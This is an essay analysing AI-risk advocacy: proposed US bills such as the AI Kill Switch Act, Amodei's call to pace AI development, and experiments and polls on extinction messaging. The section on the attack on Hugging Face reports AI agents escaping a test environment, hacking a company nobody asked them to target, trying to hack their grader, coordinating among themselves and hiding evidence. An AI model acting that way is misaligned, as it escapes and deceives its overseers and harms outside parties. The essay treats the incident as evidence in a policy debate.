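The AI Kill Switch Act would be the nearest thing to an off switch in American law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session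 ended.

The Act is much narrower than MIRI's request. It is a way to withdraw a dangerous product, whereas MIRI wants a way to stop people from creating one. The Act covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year by offering it to others. A company that trained a superintelligence and kept it in its own datacenter would apparently be exempt, and so would every company outside American jurisdiction.

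On 28 July, employees of the AI companies asked for something closer to MIRI's version in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society may need to gain time to deal with emerging risks, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signers and notes that they asked for preparation, not for anyone to change pace now.

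The request addresses the problem they describe. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each fears losing its customers if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the puzzle in which two prisoners each do worse because neither can rely on the other. If companies could check on their rivals, they would have less to fear from slowing down.

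Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and "slightly vague", and suggested that its authors had the political climate in mind. The vagueness probably also helped them collect signatures inside companies that were competing as hard as ever. The signers have credibility that outside campaigners lack, since they know the systems and could lose money if regulators take their advice. But an engineer could sign the letter and continue making AI more powerful without contradicting anything in it.

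### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase in September for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he asks companies to actually slow down, not just prepare to. He saw little point in the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The systems at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying alignment in them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

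His plan has three parts:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check safety practices during training and not just the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

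Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting technical progress.

A listener who rejects the extinction premise can easily accept Amodei's message. She does have to believe that a year or two of research would accomplish something, and MIRI's researchers don't believe that. The message can therefore fail to persuade people who are very pessimistic about AI risk, as well as people who are very optimistic.

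Amodei also argues against the ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely.

Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this runs two objections together. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The question matters for MIRI's off switch because, if Amodei's only objection is that China would carry on, he should welcome preparations that might bring China in. If he would oppose even a pause that everyone joined, then China matters little to his position, and the real disagreement is over whether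 anybody can make superintelligence safe.

The fear of China is also an obstacle to Amodei's proposal, because a listener who thinks a slowdown would hand China the lead will reject it however mild it is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives such a listener some reason to reconsider. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. No one has tried such a policy, so these are only estimates, but they address the doubt that many politicians actually have.

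Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly backed the essay, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. But the two governments that mattered most, those of the US and China, were hostile. As Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies did sign a voluntary accord on safety audits.

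Working with embedded evaluators was the one part of the plan that a company could carry out alone, and Anthropic had begun doing so by November. Mowshowitz thinks the promise has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because Anthropic and OpenAI have trade secrets to protect and don't give the evaluators everything an employee would see.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three serious proposals in Congress as of early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. They consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest. The bill, whose sponsors include one Republican, would let a federal agency set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately,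 but most other provisions would take 18 months. Amodei warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, the ordinary safety rules would come too late, and preventing a takeover would depend on officials' willingness to use the emergency powers.

### Harms that people already believe in

People can object to higher electricity bills without having a view about superintelligence. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict datacenters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators then voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering datacenters. No bill about extinction has come near that margin. The White House's March legislative framework also asked Congress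 to keep electricity affordable, as well as to protect children, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

MIRI objects that solving these problems would do nothing about superintelligence, and the bills support that objection. One would require companies to disclose how much energy and water their datacenters use, and another would make them pay the full cost of their power. A company that complied with both could still train any AI system it liked. Restrictions on datacenters can slow AI down by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build in another state or country.

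The support may also disappear with the grievance. Someone who opposes a datacenter because of her electricity bill has no reason to keep opposing it once the company pays the bill. Some politicians connect the two subjects. William Lawrence, a newly elected Michigan Democrat, campaigned mainly against local datacenters and also called for a pause on AI development. But his voters may have cared only about the datacenters.

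Campaigns against misuse overlap more with the concern about extinction. A person who worries that AI will help criminals carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons has good reason to want governments to test a model before its release. The same tests might reveal that a model is becoming hard to control. But testing only before release is better suited to preventing misuse, because criminals can't easily misuse an unreleased model, while a superintelligence could escape from the company testing it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three bills from December, would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, which matters much more to someone who fears losing control.

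A campaign can even ask for a complete halt without claiming that everyone will die. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to stop all development of the most advanced AI. It was modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Phil Aroneanu, its director, argues that Congress works slowly and needs time to write good laws. People can agree with that whatever their p(doom). But someone persuaded by this argument would expect the halt to end when the laws were ready, while MIRI wants one that could last for decades.

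### The incrementalist case

Most people who work on AI safety prefer modest requests, partly because politicians might grant them. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Alexander describes these people, himself included, as uncertain and confused. They think there is perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance that AI will turn against humanity in a catastrophic way, but they worry that too long a delay could also be dangerous. They therefore want companies to be honest about what they are doing, the more responsible companies to stay competitive, and researchers to learn how AI systems come to have goals. They plan to decide what to do once AI is closer to being dangerous, when they expect to understand the threat better and have more of the public on their side.

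The incrementalists think a moderate tone keeps academics, officials and companies willing to talk to them. Alexander notes that MIRI and the incrementalists each say what they believe, and that each also happens to think its own message is better public relations. He describes his own efforts, with some irony, as urging OpenAI to be "25% more transparent or whatever".

He reports that MIRI compares this approach to putting on a hard hat before an asteroid strikes. The comparison is unfair to some of the measures. Audits, incident reports and embedded evaluators are more like telescopes, which can't stop an asteroid but are needed to find it before anyone would launch a rocket to deflect it. People could use them to find out whether they need to do something drastic. MIRI could fairly answer that somebody also has to prepare the means to stop the danger.

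MIRI's complaint can be put more exactly in terms of the share of extinction risk that a system of audits would remove. That share probably depends on how hard alignment is. An auditor can catch a careless company that skips a test, but if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, careful companies will fail too, and the audits will remove hardly any of the risk. If the audits instead removed a twentieth of the risk, however large it is, a pessimist would have more reason to want them than an optimist, unless they would take the place of something stronger. They would save, on average, 8 million of the people now alive if the risk is 2 percent, and 360 million if it is 90 percent.

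Modest laws might also take the place of stronger ones. A senator who has voted for audits can tell worried constituents that he has dealt with AI. But a government that has learned to inspect datacenters for one purpose could more easily inspect them for another, and MIRI's treaty would need many inspectors.

Events since 2023 partly support the incrementalists. The heads of the AI companies accepted a sentence containing no demands, and their employees later asked for the means to slow down. By December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would let regulators set a limit, though Congress had not passed any of them. Hashim thinks politicians went from vague remarks about doing something to serious legislation within a few months. But the industry's own systems began attacking other companies in those same months, so it is hard to give moderate advocacy all the credit.

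Alexander's approach depends on warnings that come early enough to act on and that people who doubt the extinction premise will accept.

### What the attack on Hugging Face gave advocates

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in computer security. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei writes that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the good of the group and tried to hack the program grading them. When Sanders announced his bill, he quoted the agents' messages to one another, including "We should obey collective", according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). He also said that they had tried to hide the evidence.

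This incident is better evidence for doubters than another warning. A listener who distrusts Yudkowsky doesn't have to take his word for it, and OpenAI had every reason to wish it hadn't happened. Someone who gave the extinction premise a 5 percent chance, and who thinks such an incident is twice as likely if the premise is true, should now give it almost 10 percent.

How much the attack should change her mind depends on which part of the premise she doubted. It supports the claim that present methods can produce systems that do things their makers never intended, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It also somewhat supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that AI systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out, since more than a thousand agents did roughly that. But these agents all belonged to one company, so they are weaker evidence of how rival companies'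 systems would treat each other.

OpenAI had built the test to make the agents pursue advanced hacking, so the attack doesn't show that they had lasting goals of their own. The failures were their escape and their choice of target. Alberto says people can read the recent hacks as either the behaviour of an uncontrollable technology or negligence across the industry. He thinks the difference doesn't matter for his purposes, but it matters a lot for policy. Better containment and outside inspectors could fix negligence, while a ban makes more sense if careful companies would fail too. Amodei points out that other companies, including his own, have had similar but less serious incidents. That makes it harder to blame OpenAI alone, but it doesn't rule out negligence across the industry.

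It also doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could soon take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but even that would be very far from extinction.

Sceptics can also cite the attack as evidence. It fits the Mechanize writers' prediction of a middle range in which people can notice problems and correct them. In July agents caused visible trouble, and OpenAI then paused part of its development work. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. This episode doesn't resolve Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about a stronger system that behaves well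 until nobody can stop it.

The attack seems to have persuaded people who were already concerned about AI to ask for stronger action. It is harder to find somebody who was calm before July and alarmed afterwards. Amodei says the attack was one of two things that persuaded him to slow down, but he had already put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Sanders had called AI an existential threat in March. Trump, who was not worried, continued to oppose a slowdown.

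Moran, the Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, is probably not a counterexample. He and Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, so they had probably written most of it beforehand. That would explain why the bill might not require companies to report another attack like this one. It covers incidents that occur outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

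## What experiments and polls show

Hearing about the attack on Hugging Face did alarm some people who had been calm. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm held that summer with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. In late July, participants heard a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, participants heard the story of the attack instead. Most had never heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

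The story of the attack may not have caused all of the change, because Engagious also altered other parts of the script. For the August version, it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious also doesn't say how many people took part or who paid.

The first round produced another useful result. Participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A study that measures only support for a policy can therefore say little about whether people believe the extinction premise. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

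- **Belief:** how likely a person thinks it is that superintelligence would kill everyone.
- **Concern:** how much AI worries them, for any reason.
- **Support:** whether they favour a particular policy.
- **Trust:** whether they believe the speaker about this and other things.

Nobody appears to have tested how the claim that everyone will die affects any of these outcomes among people who reject it, though researchers have studied similar questions.

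### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups.

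The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about the same as one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, that rise could easily have been due to chance.

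So a few headlines can make people take the danger slightly more seriously, which counts against the idea that most people recoil from the subject. But participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can believe AI could kill everyone while being confident that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

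Their averages also combine believers and doubters. If four-fifths of readers moved up by 0.4 points and the remaining fifth, all firm doubters, moved down by 0.3, the average would still rise by 0.26. And the readers saw what looked like ordinary news rather than a campaigner asking for a worldwide ban, so they had less reason to suspect a motive.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

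Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments mainly to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent sign of it. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the best evidence for distraction in the project. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce that result. Its estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction and was probably noise.

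People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Advocates of the extinction message can fairly cite these results against the claim that it makes the public forget about bias or job losses, though the results only cover a single reading.

Lennard's complaint was partly about executives, though, and an experiment on readers can't test that part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against distraction in individuals, but notes that talk of extinction could still affect which research gets funded and what regulators attend to. Ministers have limited time, so they may have to choose between risks even if voters can worry about them all at once.

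One result is awkward for the argument that doubters already know how bad extinction would be. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate harms. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, got a more intuitive answer when they asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 possible harms. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. (The Transformative Futures Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, paid for that survey. The researchers who answered were a small fraction of the 8,000 invited.)

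Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact would be, which may have been too vague to separate a disaster from the end of humanity. Or some people may not picture extinction as much worse than mass unemployment until somebody makes them think about it. In that case, a vivid message could achieve more than the bridge example suggested. But in both surveys, people considered existential risks less likely than other harms, and describing everyone's death doesn't address that.

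### Longer articles about catastrophe

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people several pages to read, much more than five headlines. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", changes readers' immediate opinions, and found little or no effect. To check that their method could detect a change at all, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

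Among the 97 readers who passed a comprehension test, opinions of AI's effect on society worsened and faith in safety testing fell. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. It was about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. Opinions almost certainly changed, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure by how much.

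The result closest to the extinction premise was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked readers whether people might lose control of AI, for instance by becoming unable to turn it off, and couldn't tell whether the articles had changed their answers. They used different statements before and after the reading, which avoids repetition but makes a small change harder to detect. The articles clearly lowered readers' opinion of AI, but may or may not have persuaded them that people could lose control of it.

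Incrementalists who want audits may not welcome this loss of faith in safety testing, but MIRI might, since it thinks careful companies will fail too. Hou and colleagues didn't ask readers about audits or the policy MIRI wants. They compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier ones, so some of the change could come from readers guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Another 718 people in the same project read neutral articles, and the data are public, so someone could make a better comparison between the two groups. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean ministry supported the work, and neither has an obvious stake in the extinction message.

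### Soares's talk at Harvard

Soares, who co-wrote the book, also co-wrote the only study of its argument. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

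They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went on largely unimpeded. That condition brings the question unusually close to the extinction premise. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't move. The change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

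| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing at all. The figure for experts is based on only two people who changed their minds, which is too few to conclude that the argument puts experts off.

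But newcomers to the subject are not necessarily doubters. Before the talk, people who knew little gave much the same estimates as everyone else, and the median answer was already between 40 and 60 percent. Researchers asked AI specialists almost the same question in 2023, without the condition about unimpeded companies, and the median answer was 5 percent. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people who found the title ridiculous presumably stayed away.

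About 38 of the 89 people put the risk below 40 percent before the talk, and about 31 did afterwards. Kestin and Soares found that a person's first estimate didn't significantly predict whether they would change it. This is weak evidence that people with low estimates can change their minds, but the group was small and probably included few who rejected the premise outright.

There was no control group, so the effect of the argument can't be separated from the audience's wish to be agreeable to the speaker, although the answers were anonymous. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the talk looks more persuasive than it was. The result fits MIRI's hope that the long version of its case can persuade people who come to hear it, but it doesn't show how many people the short version keeps away.

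### Which messages people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

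Jobs came first of the six, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers argue for campaigns about everyday harms, so the result suits their strategy, but they also take the risk of extinction seriously and had no reason to want the extinction theme to fail.

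The method measures which messages people prefer, so a message could finish last of the 18 and still make people more willing to sign a petition. Participants also didn't sign an actual petition. An average can hide a small number of people who care intensely, and a campaign may need a few thousand committed volunteers more than millions of mildly interested readers. Still, if the aim is a petition that many people will sign, the test gives a campaigner who can buy only one advertisement a good reason not to make it about extinction.

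Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most of the public will probably dismiss a message as stark as the book's title because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and some findings point the other way. Hoes and Gilardi's readers moved slightly towards the extinction headlines. Weapons of mass destruction and danger to children both beat existential risk as themes, although such weapons also kill people and focus groups discussing children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. It seems likelier that people pass over extinction because they can't connect it with anything they have seen, an explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues also propose. The August focus groups fit that explanation too, since a real incident succeeded where famous executives' warnings had failed.

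### How many people believe it, and how many want restrictions

Polls can show whether people who want restrictions also expect extinction, though they can't show what effect a message has. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll for The Argument that asked American voters about both extinction and their political priorities. A week later the AI Policy Institute, which studies advanced AI and polls the public about it, asked voters about regulation and published the answers in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* gauged concern by asking voters to pick the word or phrase closest to their view of AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives a poll figure for outright opposition to superhuman AI.

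| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Jain | The same voters | AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |
| Institute for Family Studies | US voters | AI is "a big threat" | 36% |
| Institute for Family Studies | The same voters | AI is "concerning" | 35% |
| Transformer | US public, 2025 | Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% |
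| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | They favour federal oversight (eight wordings) | 59–78% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% |

Support for restrictions is far more common than the belief that extinction is likely. In the June samples, 86% of voters wanted an off switch and 27% thought extinction likely. If the samples were alike, at least 59% of voters, and more than two-thirds of those who wanted an off switch, supported it without thinking extinction likely. Many people therefore back restrictions for other reasons, or because a smaller risk is enough for them.

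A permanent ban on superhuman AI has far less support than mild restrictions do. The share of people who say nobody should ever develop superhuman AI is close to the share who think extinction is likely. These may not be the same people, since the figures come from separate polls and someone could oppose superhuman AI for religious reasons or out of fear of losing their job. None of these figures measures support for MIRI's treaty.

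Support can also shrink when people hear of an alternative. When AI Policy Institute offered voters a datacenter with mandatory safeguards, support for banning datacenters fell by 19 points. A poll that offers only a ban or no ban will therefore count as ban supporters some people who would be content with rules. The institute's report argues for regulation, and its title makes clear that the institute welcomes the result, but the eight wordings are a useful check, and even the least popular attracted a clear majority.

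The question in The Argument's poll also differs slightly from the extinction premise. A voter who accepts the premise but, like Piper, expects nobody to build superintelligence should answer that extinction is unlikely, so the poll may undercount people who accept the premise. It may also overcount them, because respondents lose nothing by calling a disaster "likely".

The voters' priorities suggest that many of them don't act on their answer about extinction. Of all voters, 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, leaving about 2 percent who did both. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, there may be no real difference between the two groups. Two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority did not expect extinction.

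This is a problem for MIRI's theory that politicians will act once they understand that everyone will die. Among voters, at least, believing something like the premise seems to make hardly any difference to how much AI matters to them. Perhaps their belief is shallow, and someone who had absorbed it would behave differently. They may also see nothing they can do. The poll predates the attack on Hugging Face and the autumn's warnings, so the figures may have changed.

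### Why people support restrictions

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing and banning advanced AI, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a German survey from the same year and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate.

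These correlations can't show that persuading someone of the risk would make her a supporter. They do suggest that two people with the same p(doom) may disagree about a law because only one of them trusts the people who would enforce it. Trust mattered in the focus groups too, where conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men shared Vance's worry that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is close to MIRI's answer to that worry, without having to accept MIRI's premise.

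Agreement with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority is an even poorer measure of belief. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70 percent of voters agreed with it. So did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93 percent of Soares's audience before he spoke. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59 percent of Americans agreed, and examined the reasons others gave for disagreeing. Only 23.4 percent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others thought that other threats were more urgent, or that AI might become dangerous later but wasn't yet. A message that proved extinction possible would not answer those objections.

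### What research on other threats adds

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, a modest effect. They worked better when the message also told people what to do and assured them that it would help. The paper found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

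An earlier study, *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), found that people reacted most defensively, for example with denial, when they felt strong fear and had little sense that anything would help. Both analyses found that a frightening message is more effective when it includes a feasible action, but the earlier one found worse results for messages without one.

Most of this research concerns health. A smoker who sees a diseased lung already accepts that smoking causes cancer, and she can stop smoking. Someone who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone may accept neither the cause nor the danger, and can't sign a treaty by herself. The average of 0.29 is therefore not a sound basis for predicting the effect of the extinction message. The finding about remedies probably carries over better, because it concerns what frightened people do next. It suggests that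 advocates should attach a believable request to the warning, such as a call to a representative about a particular bill. Yudkowsky instead said in 2023 that he expected governments to refuse and everyone to die.

Climate change is a closer comparison, since individuals can't solve it alone and some people deny the premise. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them, a gloomy text meant to provoke negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any other intervention, by about 12 percent. But no intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several, including the gloomy text, made them do less. Other interventions did the most to raise belief in climate change and support for climate policy, but only by 2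 or 3 percent.

If AI is similar, the extinction message could spread widely and still do little for a treaty, so the number of people who share it would be a misleading sign of success. More worrying for MIRI, the benefits in the climate study were largely confined to people who weren't sceptical to begin with. Climate sceptics may be harder to persuade than people who doubt AI risk, because they have had decades to harden their opinions and attach them to a political party, which most AI doubters have not. The study is a reason to test the message on AI doubters separately, but it doesn't show how they would respond.

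### The experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would first identify people who doubt the premise. Researchers could ask a large online panel how likely it is that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone, then invite back those who answer below 5 percent. Mixing in other questions and waiting a week or two before the follow-up would make it harder for participants to guess the study's purpose.

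They would then assign the doubters at random to five groups. One reads an article unrelated to AI. The other four read the same evidence from the same named speaker, in versions that differ in two respects:

| | Asks for a worldwide ban | Asks for outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens with "everyone will die"** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Opens with "nobody has shown this would be safe"** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

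Comparing the rows shows the effect of the claim, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the request. Existing studies combine the claim and the request or leave one out. If readers are put off by the ban but not by the prediction of death, results will differ between the columns but not between the rows. If the claim and the request make each other less persuasive, Group 1 will do worse than either difference would suggest.

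Afterwards, everyone answers questions on all four outcomes. Existing experiments have neglected trust the most, though much of the case against the message depends on it. A good way to measure trust would be to have the speaker add a second claim, such as that an AI company skipped its safety tests, and ask readers how likely they think it is. In the earlier example with invented numbers, also hearing the extinction claim cancelled the second claim's effect on a doubter. Testing real readers would show whether the extinction claim weakens the second claim by anywhere near that much.

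The experiment is feasible. Suppose 20 percent of doubters would support a given restriction after reading the unrelated article. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or 5,500 in all. If half of the panel were doubters, researchers would have to screen about 11,000 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

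The experiment would be more realistic if researchers asked the same people again after a month, since opinions formed in ten minutes often fade. They could also let another group choose between articles by title alone, because an experiment that pays people to read to the end can't show whether the title would have put them off reading. This matters because MIRI's plan depends on a slogan that gets people to look further.

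An online panel would still include hardly any legislators or their staff, who are MIRI's main audience. An advocacy group that already writes to hundreds of offices could test them cheaply with two honest letters, one opening with extinction and the other with the lack of any proof of safety. It would randomly assign one letter to each office and count how many offices agree to a meeting after each version.
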